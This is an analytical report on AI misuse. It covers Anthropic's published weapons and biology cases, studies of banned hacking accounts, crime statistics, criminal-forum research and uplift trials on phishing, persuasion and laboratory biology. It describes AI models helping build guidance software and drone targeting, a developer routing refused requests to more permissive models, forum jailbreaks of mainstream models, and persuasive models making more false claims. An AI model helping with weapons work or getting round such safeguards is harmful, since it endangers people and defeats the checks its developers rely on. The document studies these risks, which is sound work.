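Governments and United Nations panels have traditionally pieced together secret weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. An AI developer sees the requests for software and documents but very little of the hardware. Anthropic described six weapons cases in September 2026, three from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen. In the cases that involved designing weapons, the operators already had access to the hardware and some expertise with it.

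The cell in northern Yemen, GTG-87001, was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. It used Claude Code in place of human engineers to develop guidance software. The operators ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all.

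Anthropic does not name the cell's organisation, but Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the context makes clear it was the Houthis, the Iran-backed militia. An armed group that controls territory has little to fear from the local police and can fire rockets more or less openly. It may be shorter of engineers than of materials or a place to test, and Claude replaced engineering labour.

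The cell test-fired a guided rocket. Within hours the operators asked Claude why the test had failed, which is the main evidence that it failed. Claude couldn't make the rocket work, but it could help them learn from each failure, which may reduce the number of tests a programme needs. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. Banning the accounts cannot undo the work, because the cell had already built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

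GTG-27005 was a small team in Russia, probably freelancers who did both civilian and military work. Eight of their nine accounts contained only ordinary jobs. From mid-May 2026 they used Claude Code to build software for a swarm of explosive drones, and trained its image recognition on combat footage from Ukraine. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but were still some way from a usable weapon. They said Russian state bodies had funded them, which Anthropic could not verify.

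The team designed the drones to select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They clearly wanted to kill, but the software would have chosen whom to kill. If it misidentified a civilian as a soldier, the death would be partly an accident, like the hospital damage in the earlier example of the thief.

In the case of GTG-17002, a defence researcher in China used Claude to build about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. The software ranked an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, and assigned aircraft to them over several days. The researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases. Anthropic found links to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences.

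Planning software needs no materials and is easy to revise; this suite went through 12 versions. But the suite's value in a war would depend on whether its assumptions about real radars and missiles were right, and an impressive simulation can easily be wrong about both. Two other Chinese cases also mainly involved desk work. One operator produced a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, and had Claude criticise each draft as a hostile reviewer. Another compiled briefings for senior officials on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers.

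The Russian procurement case, GTG-27006, is the clearest attempt to use AI to get around the materials limit. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong and to write to suppliers without revealing the final customer. The manager described this in briefings as a way around European export controls. Claude and other tools also automated much of the clerical work, such as comparing prices for about 40 items in each tender.

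Suppliers still had to agree to sell, and Anthropic could not confirm that every customer belonged to the Russian state or its defence industry. The work included a contract to build a hospital for a National Guard unit. Anthropic considers this kind of activity especially hard to detect because a price enquiry or a list of suppliers looks ordinary by itself.

An operator linked to Iran, GTG-30005, used Claude to compile targeting handbooks on US naval forces. The handbooks included the names of American personnel, taken from photo captions, and a list of websites that revealed ships' movements. The operator also had Claude catalogue known weaknesses in equipment used on ships. All of this information was public, so AI mostly saved the labour of collecting and sorting it. An attacker would still need a weapon and the ship's current position, and Anthropic reports no attack that used the handbooks.

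People will disagree about how many of these cases are misuse. Armed forces everywhere develop weapons, many of them lawfully, and a system that intercepts torpedoes protects sailors. Anthropic's usage policy bans weapons design, and the company does not offer Claude in China or Russia, so it can show fairly easily that these users broke its rules. Whether they also did wrong in a wider sense depends on the weapon, the war and who is judging. The drone team's choice of targets in Ukraine is more clearly wrong than the torpedo proposal.

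### Five cases in biology

Anthropic also described five cases of scientists whose work with Claude could support the development of biological weapons. It withheld their names, their countries and most technical details.

| Research | Claude's part | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus, with work planned at a military institute | Edited research documents; helped build the platform through which scientists reached AI models | Blocked the original request for help with a grant application |
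| Adapting a bird flu virus to mammals | Helped with study design, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block the work, which aimed to weaken a virus |
| Designing new molecules from animal venoms, mainly as medicines | Helped build a catalogue and design software | Largely did not block the work |
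| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and quarterly progress reports | Largely did not block the work |

Claude's contribution varied widely. Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher got mainly clerical help, because the weaker models could not do expert biology. For the grant application drafted in an hour, a much newer model, Opus 5, supplied the central hypothesis and the experimental design as well as the text. The applicants would still have needed money, a secure laboratory and skilled staff to carry out the plan. These scientists appear to have had better access to those resources than any lone attacker, so AI did not have to overcome the limits on materials and skill for them.

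The request about the mosquito-borne virus came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Its developer had added a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the developer returned within days and began routing biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the routing code, which the developer had described as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

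A refusal by one company therefore achieves little if another company's equally capable model will answer. Refusal achieved more in the bird flu case, where the researcher had to use weaker models instead. Anthropic's safeguards affected how much Claude could contribute to the two scientists' research, but did not stop either of them from doing it.

### The difficulty of judging intent

Dual use is especially hard to handle in biology because the same experiment can serve protective or harmful purposes. Learning which changes would let bird flu spread among mammals could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early. It could also help someone create such a strain, and the work could cause an accident even if everyone involved means well. Filtering requests by their text cannot establish which purpose the scientist has in mind.

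Anthropic does not assert that the five scientists meant harm, and some may not know the purpose of their work. Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, and most believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If a modern state ran a similar programme, its scientists could describe their work to Claude honestly and still be helping to build a weapon.

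Anthropic takes openly stated malice as a sign that an actor is probably not very sophisticated. The Florida analyst typed out his plan, but a capable weapons developer has good reason to present a request as medical research. Safeguards that depend on stated intent will therefore tend to catch less capable people and miss more dangerous ones. Anthropic's investigators relied more on context, such as the military institute, the hidden location of an account, or the toxin researcher's instruction to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports.

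Each of these clues has an innocent explanation. A scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to hide their location to use Claude even for cancer research. Researchers may keep reports vague to protect unpublished results, and military institutes also study diseases to protect soldiers. The clues are more worrying together, but they don't establish intent to harm. Anthropic has documented breaches of its rules and reasons for concern, but if misuse requires intent to harm, it has not shown that any of the five cases was misuse.

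Cremieux Recueil's *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (2026), a guest essay by an anonymous biologist, objects to Anthropic's whole approach. It appeared three months before the September cases. The biologist argues that all technology is dual use, so Anthropic has to show that AI in biology has an unusually bad balance of harm to benefit before anyone restricts it. That demand is reasonable where restrictions would delay medicines, but weaker for research that might start a pandemic, because proof of harm could come too late to prevent the harm.

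Others doubt the evidence itself. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic makes claims nobody can verify and the media repeat them uncritically. Anthropic does not name the scientists or the biological agents. This protects scientists who may be innocent and avoids spreading dangerous information, but it also prevents other biologists from judging how alarming the research was.

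Two outside experts who read Anthropic's report before publication were more alarmed than the company. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw evidence in the report that bad actors were covertly seeking help from advanced models. Both went further than the published facts, and Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the virus research into a weapon.

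Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not treat the five cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat. Like Weber, it wants to limit the most advanced biology capabilities to vetted users. Vetting could make covert access harder for a military laboratory, but vetting that relied heavily on nationality or institution would also shut out many of the civilian scientists Anthropic found.

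## How common misuse is

The cases described so far show what some people have done with AI, but not how many people do it. The striking cases that investigators choose to publish might look much the same whether misuse was rare or widespread. Calculating a rate requires counting both the misuse and the total it is part of, such as all accounts, break-ins or scams. The rate matters to the precursor claim because people can't learn from present misuse how quickly dangerous abilities spread unless they know whether misuse is growing.

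Records of banned accounts, reports from victims and conversations among criminals come closer than case reports to measuring the rate of misuse. But they all miss some of it, and nobody knows how much.

### One count under two detection rates

Suppose an AI company bans 800 accounts for hacking in a year. If its monitoring catches 80% of the hackers who use its models, there were 1,000 of them and it missed 200. If it catches only 8%, there were 10,000 and it missed 9,200. The company would report 800 bans in either case.

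Comparing one year with the next doesn't solve the problem. If the company bans 1,600 accounts the following year, the number of hackers may have doubled, or the company may have caught 16% of the same 10,000 hackers instead of 8%. Crime figures have a similar weakness, because victims may become more or less willing to report crimes.

A company could estimate its detection rate by having people closely examine a random sample of accounts, including those its filters had passed. But if only one account in 100,000 belonged to a hacker, reviewers would have to examine a million accounts to find about ten hackers.

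### The accounts that Anthropic banned

The largest published study of this kind of record among the sources here is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers picked accounts with enough detail on file to analyse, so the study doesn't include every account banned for hacking in that year, or a random sample of them.

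The researchers summarised what each user had done and matched the summary against MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that security teams use to describe attacks. It groups attack techniques by tactic, meaning an aim such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. They recorded 13,873 uses of 482 techniques, and between them the users pursued all 14 tactics.

The users of 560 accounts (67.3%) had developed malware with AI, and 64.7% had used it to disguise files or code. Only 6.5%, the users of 54 accounts, had used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Most of these users were therefore using Claude to prepare attacks.

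The finding that two thirds used AI to write malware can't be generalized to all criminals who use AI, because the study left out people whom Anthropic banned only for fraud or propaganda. The requirement for detailed records may also have raised the figure, since building a malicious program over several weeks leaves a much longer record than asking a single question. The figure does not measure how many of the programs worked or harmed anyone.

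*Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary of the study, concludes that the data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing, since they may avoid Anthropic's models. That seems likely, although some capable groups did use Claude, including the suspected Russian spies in Anthropic's September cases.

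Guru and colleagues also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three components: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and how much damage was done or could have been done. Cyber risk formulas usually multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the result zero. The researchers added them so that a user who had built working malware but had no known victims would still get a substantial score.

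The score therefore measures how much attention an account deserves and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. An inexperienced user who accidentally produced a dangerous program could score well above zero. That would be worth investigating, but it would not be misuse, because the user intended no harm.

### Whether the banned users became more dangerous

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues conclude that more attackers are using AI and that they are moving towards riskier activities.

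The study compares shares of a selected sample, so it offers little support for the claim about numbers. It offers more support for the claim about activities. In the second half of the year, the researchers saw more searching for user accounts on victims' systems and more automated copying of data, and less malware development and phishing. But these changes were modest, between 6% and 12%, and the median user used 16 techniques in both halves.

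Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk scores. For every 100 low-risk accounts, there were about 50 at medium risk or above in the first half and about 128 in the second. To explain the whole rise, better detection would need to have made riskier accounts roughly two and a half times more likely to end up in the study, relative to low-risk ones.

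That change is large but possible. Anthropic detected its first espionage campaign run largely by AI in September 2025, around the start of the second half, and presumably began looking for others like it. A change in how accounts were banned could have had the same effect. For example, if automated filters blocked more minor offenders before they left a detailed record, the remaining accounts would look more dangerous on average.

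Better models could also have raised the scores, since one component measures how much the model contributed. The same criminal making the same request might have got more help in early 2026 than a year earlier. That would increase the risk, but it wouldn't mean that criminals had become more skilled or ambitious.

The rise was also mostly from low risk to medium. Guru and colleagues write that a majority of users had a medium score in the second half. Since 56.1% scored medium or higher, that leaves at most about 6% who scored high or critical. Some of the rise is probably real, because Google's investigators later found agents at work inside victims' networks, but we can't tell from the study how much.

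### Break-ins that investigators examined

Firms that investigate break-ins start from the victims, so an attacker can't escape their notice by switching to another company's AI model. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of such investigations during 2025. Google Cloud, Mandiant's parent company, writes in *Announcing M-Trends 2026* that attackers were using AI inside networks they had broken into, but that it does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches. It blames basic human and systemic failures for the vast majority of successful intrusions.

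AI could still play a large role. Failing to install an update is a human error, but an attacker may need AI to find the organisation that made it before somebody installs the update. Investigators could also easily miss the use of AI at an earlier stage.

Verizon, an American telecommunications company, publishes a yearly study of breaches. The latest covers more than 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries, including 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026). Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, and that flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time. A year earlier, 20% of breaches had begun with a flaw, according to Mishcon de Reya.

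Attackers can exploit a flaw without AI, so the 31% doesn't measure AI's role. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that flaws have been the most common way in among Mandiant's cases for six years running, since before ChatGPT existed. Some readers still took the 31% as a measure of AI's role, including Reuters in its headline *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026). Verizon's press release encouraged this mistake by describing the breaches in that 31% as happening "in an AI world".

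The same article reports that email phishing declined in 2025, even though writing a convincing email is among the easiest criminal tasks for a language model. Voice phishing, done by telephone, rose to become the second most common way in, at 11% of cases. Some callers may have used cloned voices, but a person with a good cover story can succeed without one. So how attackers get in is a poor guide to whether they used AI.

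Verizon's data on what attackers do with AI came from Anthropic. Guru and colleagues gave Verizon 11 months of data and later extended the same dataset to a full year, so their report and Verizon's do not independently confirm each other. TechTarget reports that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions in Verizon's analysis involved uncommon techniques, which supports the view that AI mostly helps attackers do familiar things on a larger scale.

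The catalogue may miss some of what is new, though. Guru and colleagues point out that ATT&CK has no entry for an agent that runs a whole attack or changes its plan without human direction. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk users had more. The operators stood out because an agent combined the techniques into one operation, which a list of separate techniques doesn't capture.

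Verizon's and Mandiant's figures are also for 2025, so they can't show how common agents had become in the intrusions of autumn 2026. Verizon notes that its data predates the latest advances in the leading models.

### What victims report to the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints from the public to its Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI classed 22,364 of these complaints (2.2%) as related to AI, with reported losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

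The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI, even without evidence that the criminal used AI. The count could therefore include someone who lost money on a fake AI company, but it would miss a victim who unknowingly spent months writing to a chatbot. The FBI's report also gives two different totals, 7,623 and 8,712, for complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency, so even the count of mentions seems rough.

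Victims can only mention AI if they notice or suspect it. Of 3,611 complaints about ransomware, 16 mentioned AI, and none of those 16 reported a loss. Yet two thirds of the users in Anthropic's study had developed malware with AI. A company whose files have been locked can't easily tell whether a person or AI wrote the program, whereas someone on a video call may well notice something odd about a face.

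AI-related complaints included $632 million in losses to investment scams, compared with more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall. The FBI argues that this gap shows many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. Some surely don't, but the figures are equally consistent with most investment scammers not using AI.

AI-related complaints involved larger losses, averaging about $40,000 compared with $20,699 for all complaints. Much of the difference arises because so many of them concerned investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI. Among investment scams, the average loss was about $145,000 in AI-related complaints and $119,000 overall. Among romance scams, the average was lower in AI-related complaints, at about $30,000 compared with $40,000 overall.

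The FBI did not record AI as a category before 2025, so its data cannot be used to measure a trend in AI-related complaints. Another approach is to check whether total losses grew faster after criminals gained access to good language models.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Increase on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
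| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Losses grew by a larger percentage in 2021 and 2022 than in any of the three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In dollars, however, the increases in 2024 and 2025 were the largest between 2021 and 2025, at $4.1 billion and $4.3 billion. Whether losses departed from their earlier trend depends on whether one expects the percentage increase or the dollar increase to stay steady.

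Neither measure isolates the effect of AI. More than half of the losses in 2025 came from complaints involving cryptocurrency, and the total also depends on how many victims complain. Even if all of the $893 million was lost because of AI, subtracting it would still leave a rise of about 20% in 2025. AI would have to cause far larger losses before its effect was clear in the national total.

### What criminals tell one another

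Criminal forums let researchers observe people whom no company has banned and no victim has reported. For *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud and hacking communities on Dread, a large dark web forum, covering February 2018 to January 2026.

Only 1,102 of these posts and comments, or 0.30%, mentioned AI. The monthly number rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT came out, but from a very low level. The hacking community produced 62% of the mentions, and even there AI came up in about one post or comment in a hundred. The researchers write that AI "saturates" the communities where criminals share knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with such a low rate.

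The communities that dealt most directly with money mentioned AI least, with three mentions in the one about defrauding banks and five in the one about laundering. This fits the fraud cases described earlier, none of which included evidence of laundering with AI.

However, the low figure shows only that these criminals did not talk much about particular AI tools, and they may still have used them often. People seldom name a tool they find ordinary, and threads about AI in the hacking community attracted no more replies than other threads, which suggests that its members had got used to the subject. The researchers also searched for 32 expressions, many of them product names, and would have missed a post that said only "AI".

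*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) focuses more on what forum members said about AI. The researchers searched a collection of more than 100 million posts by keyword and found 97,895 threads begun between November 2022 and December 2025. They analysed 3,203 of these threads by hand, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

Forum members showed a great deal of interest in misusing AI but had little success. Sellers advertised "dark AI", meaning chatbots supposedly free of safeguards, but most of the discussion was requests for free access, speculation and complaints that the code did not work. People who said they had developed one such product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". From late 2024, forum members also complained that ways around mainstream models' safeguards usually stopped working within days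 or a week.

AI mainly helped people who could already program, and they mostly used it for ordinary coding. Beginners got little from it because they could already buy or download ready-made attack tools and didn't need to write code. Hughes and colleagues saw more practical use of AI in spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, where criminals already relied on automation. But some romance scammers complained that potential victims were now talking to chatbots instead.

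The researchers also had a language model pick out threads about coding with AI, and it chose long, detailed discussions that were mostly relevant. Alone, these would have given a "wholly misleading" impression, because other uses of AI were far more common in random samples. Anthropic's choice of accounts with detailed records could mislead in much the same way.

Forums have their own selection problem, because they leave out closed groups, state hackers and anyone who keeps quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had transformed hacking, people would be selling tools and guides based on it. That argument is reasonable for products aimed at beginners, but weaker for a gang protecting a profitable method and for coding agents that criminals can get directly from a legitimate company.

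### Whether agents have overtaken the forum studies

Most of the forum evidence comes from before coding agents became popular with criminals. Hughes and colleagues therefore extended their collection to 10 July 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads, and closely read another 575. They found that forum members began adopting Claude for coding on a large scale in January 2026, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry.

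Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of AI. Members discussed agents mostly for automating bots and dull maintenance work. Several announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Others sold fake access to Claude. The researchers found no evidence up to mid-2026 of major structural change on the hacking side of cybercrime.

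That conclusion holds for people who post on open forums, but more capable attackers were already ahead of them. The activist who broke into 14 organisations with Claude's help was active in the spring of 2026, and Google reported a criminal zero-day made with AI that May. Both cases fall within the period the researchers studied. Yet the researchers had found no credible account in threads up to December 2025 of anyone using a language model to discover a new flaw, and they reported none in their update.

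Google began reporting the use of agents in live intrusions in September 2026, two months after the forum data ends, so the study can't show whether ordinary forum members have since copied those methods. But if they took up coding agents about as quickly as legitimate companies did, it would be unwise to assume they will take years to copy these methods.

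## Experiments on how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities

Case reports and counts can't show what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. Experiments can estimate this by giving AI to some people and withholding it from others. In the trials so far, AI has helped a great deal with personalising phishing emails cheaply, arguing about politics and answering biology questions on a computer. Researchers detected little benefit when novices had to do laboratory work or carry out a whole hacking attack. But most of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and within months of the main hacking trial, newer models had surpassed those it tested.

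### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with AI or with ordinary tools such as web search, then compare the results. If people chose for themselves, the most enthusiastic programmers might all choose AI, and their group would probably do better even if AI didn't help. Random assignment tends to spread these programmers evenly between the groups, so any difference in results comes from the AI or luck.

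Statisticians describe the role of luck with a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Suppose 50 novices try a task with AI and eight succeed (16%), while five of another 50 succeed without it (10%). The estimated uplift is 6 percentage points, and its standard error, a measure of how much luck could move the estimate, is:

*√(0.16 × 0.84 / 50 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 50) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 points*

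A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so here it runs from −7 to +19 points. Because the interval includes zero, researchers would call the result statistically insignificant. But it also includes an uplift of 19 points, which would nearly triple the success rate, so the trial does not show whether the tool is useless or very useful. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from 3 to 9 points and exclude zero.

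A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Power is low when few people take part or few succeed, a particular problem in misuse research because the most dangerous tasks are hard. Researchers also can't let volunteers commit crimes, so they study substitutes such as sending emails with a harmless link or attacking a practice network. AI may help more or less with the substitute than with the crime.

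### Phishing

Fred Heiding's trials are the best-known series on phishing. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) compared emails written by GPT-4 with emails that people designed using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making deceptive messages convincing. The human emails did much better. In a second trial, first reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an AI tool researched each participant and wrote them a personalized email. These emails did as well as those written by human experts.

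Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test for *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, emailing about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training.

| Trial | Participants | Generic emails | AI | Human experts | AI and people together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% | 43–81% |
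| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | about 7,700 | 3.7–4.1% | 10.0% | 24.2% | not tested |

The percentages are the shares of people who clicked on the link. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues later published the 2024 trial in a journal as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026). If its four groups were equal in size, each had about 25 people, and the confidence interval for the difference between AI and human experts would extend about 28 percentage points in each direction. So the trial is good evidence that personalised AI emails beat ordinary scam emails, but weak evidence that AI had caught up with experts.

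The university study suggests that the small open-weight models the researchers ran on their own hardware were less effective than a person at writing emails that people would click on. A senior researcher wrote 100 emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each, and people clicked on them more than twice as often as on the AI-written ones. The models tested were far weaker than the best commercial ones.

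AI was much cheaper, though. The researcher worked nearly 12 hours and got 24 clicks. The AI emails cost about 3 cents each and got 330 clicks from 3,310 emails, or roughly 30 cents a click. A spy trying to deceive one particular official would still prefer the human expert, but a criminal who needs any one of several thousand employees to click would do better with AI.

Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. That probably overstates its effect, because everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, while most people who got generic emails had none and clicked less. Among people with a medium amount of public information, 12.1% clicked on a personalised email, compared with 7.2% and 6.1% for the two generic ones. Among those with the most information, personalisation made hardly any difference, apparently because the models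 paraphrased the details until the emails became vague.

The university also let the emails past its spam filter. This probably had little effect on the results, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. The recipients were ordinary staff who had received a warning about phishing, which makes the study more realistic than one with volunteers. However, it measured clicks, which don't always lead to stolen passwords.

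In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers and deceived 11% of them. Measuring how much AI added would require knowing how many would have fallen for an ordinary scam email.

Scams that rely on long conversations may benefit more from AI. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants chatted for seven days with a person or an AI agent without knowing which was which. They trusted the agent more, and 46% did a task it asked of them, compared with 18% for the human operators. Doing a small task for a new friend is much easier than sending them one's savings, so the result may not hold for real victims. If it does, the Cambodian gangs that still employ people to chat probably have some reason other than better results.

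### Political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points.

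A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

In these experiments, tailoring arguments to each person's personality and background added less than one point, though many people have feared that AI would persuade voters this way. Telling the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked much better. Personalisation may matter more in phishing because the recipient has to believe the email is meant for them, whereas an argument about taxes can persuade people who know it was written for a general audience.

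The experiments also suggest that a persuader does not need the largest model. The researchers trained a second AI system to pick the most convincing of several replies, which raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9. That made the small model at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could do something similar without an AI company noticing.

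More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of the claims checked were accurate. When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

This doesn't mean that falsehoods persuade people better than facts. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that a model under pressure to produce many facts makes more mistakes. Science Media Centre Spain points out that neither this study nor a similar one in *Nature* claimed that inaccurate information was more persuasive.

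*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested arguments about candidates in real elections. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that the model supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the average effect of political adverts tested in 2016 and 2020.

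The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the researchers repeated the experiment around national elections in 2025. Roughly a third of the effect in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* remained more than a month later. The models made inaccurate claims even though the researchers had told them to be truthful, and they made more when arguing for some positions than for others. Nature Asia (2025) quotes two political communication researchers who attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know".

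### Whether AI is more persuasive than people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a campaign would gain by replacing skilled human persuaders with AI, a question neither 2025 study settles. The experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the topics, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

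AI was 8.2 points more persuasive than ordinary people, 5.9 points more than the fundraisers and 4.6 points more than the debaters. Debaters who then practised against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In a separate test, the fundraisers and an AI each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised about 15 pence more per person.

AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The study therefore offers little evidence that AI has found an irresistible way to argue. It does suggest that people can't easily protect themselves from large numbers of claims, because participants could barely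 tell when their partner was saying something false.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They did not test whether repeated conversations would make the effects last longer.

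### Willing listeners and scrolling voters

Participants in these trials had agreed to a conversation, and the researchers paid them for their time. In the *Nature* study, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Someone scrolling through social media hasn't agreed to a conversation and can leave after a second.

Suppose a chatbot shifts the views of everyone who talks to it for ten minutes by 10 points, and a propagandist offers it to 100,000 voters. If 1% of them talk to it for that long, the average shift across all 100,000 is only a tenth of a point. Those who do may also be unusually interested in politics, and so easier or harder to persuade than the rest. This helps explain how AI can beat champion debaters in a trial while the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi struggled to get anyone to watch its videos.

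Many people who shift on a scale of agreement only become a little more or less sure of what they already thought, so a 10-point shift doesn't mean that a tenth of voters change sides. In a real election, voters would probably hear from the other side too.

But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots willingly every week, sometimes about politics. The trials may therefore be a better guide to what the owner of a popular chatbot could do than to what a network of fake accounts could. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly warn that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

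### Biology in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. That did not show whether a beginner could use such a model to do the experiments. The research organisation Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results.

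The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the automated filters that normally block dangerous biology requests, so the filters could not have affected the results.

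Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. With so few successes, the confidence interval is wide, from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

Because so few people succeeded, the trial had low power, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers planned it, they assumed that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasts also overestimated success, expecting 12% without AI and 27% with it.

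The other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and were further ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A combined analysis of the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It is still a better summary than "no effect", and it makes a very large effect on beginners in mid-2025 unlikely.

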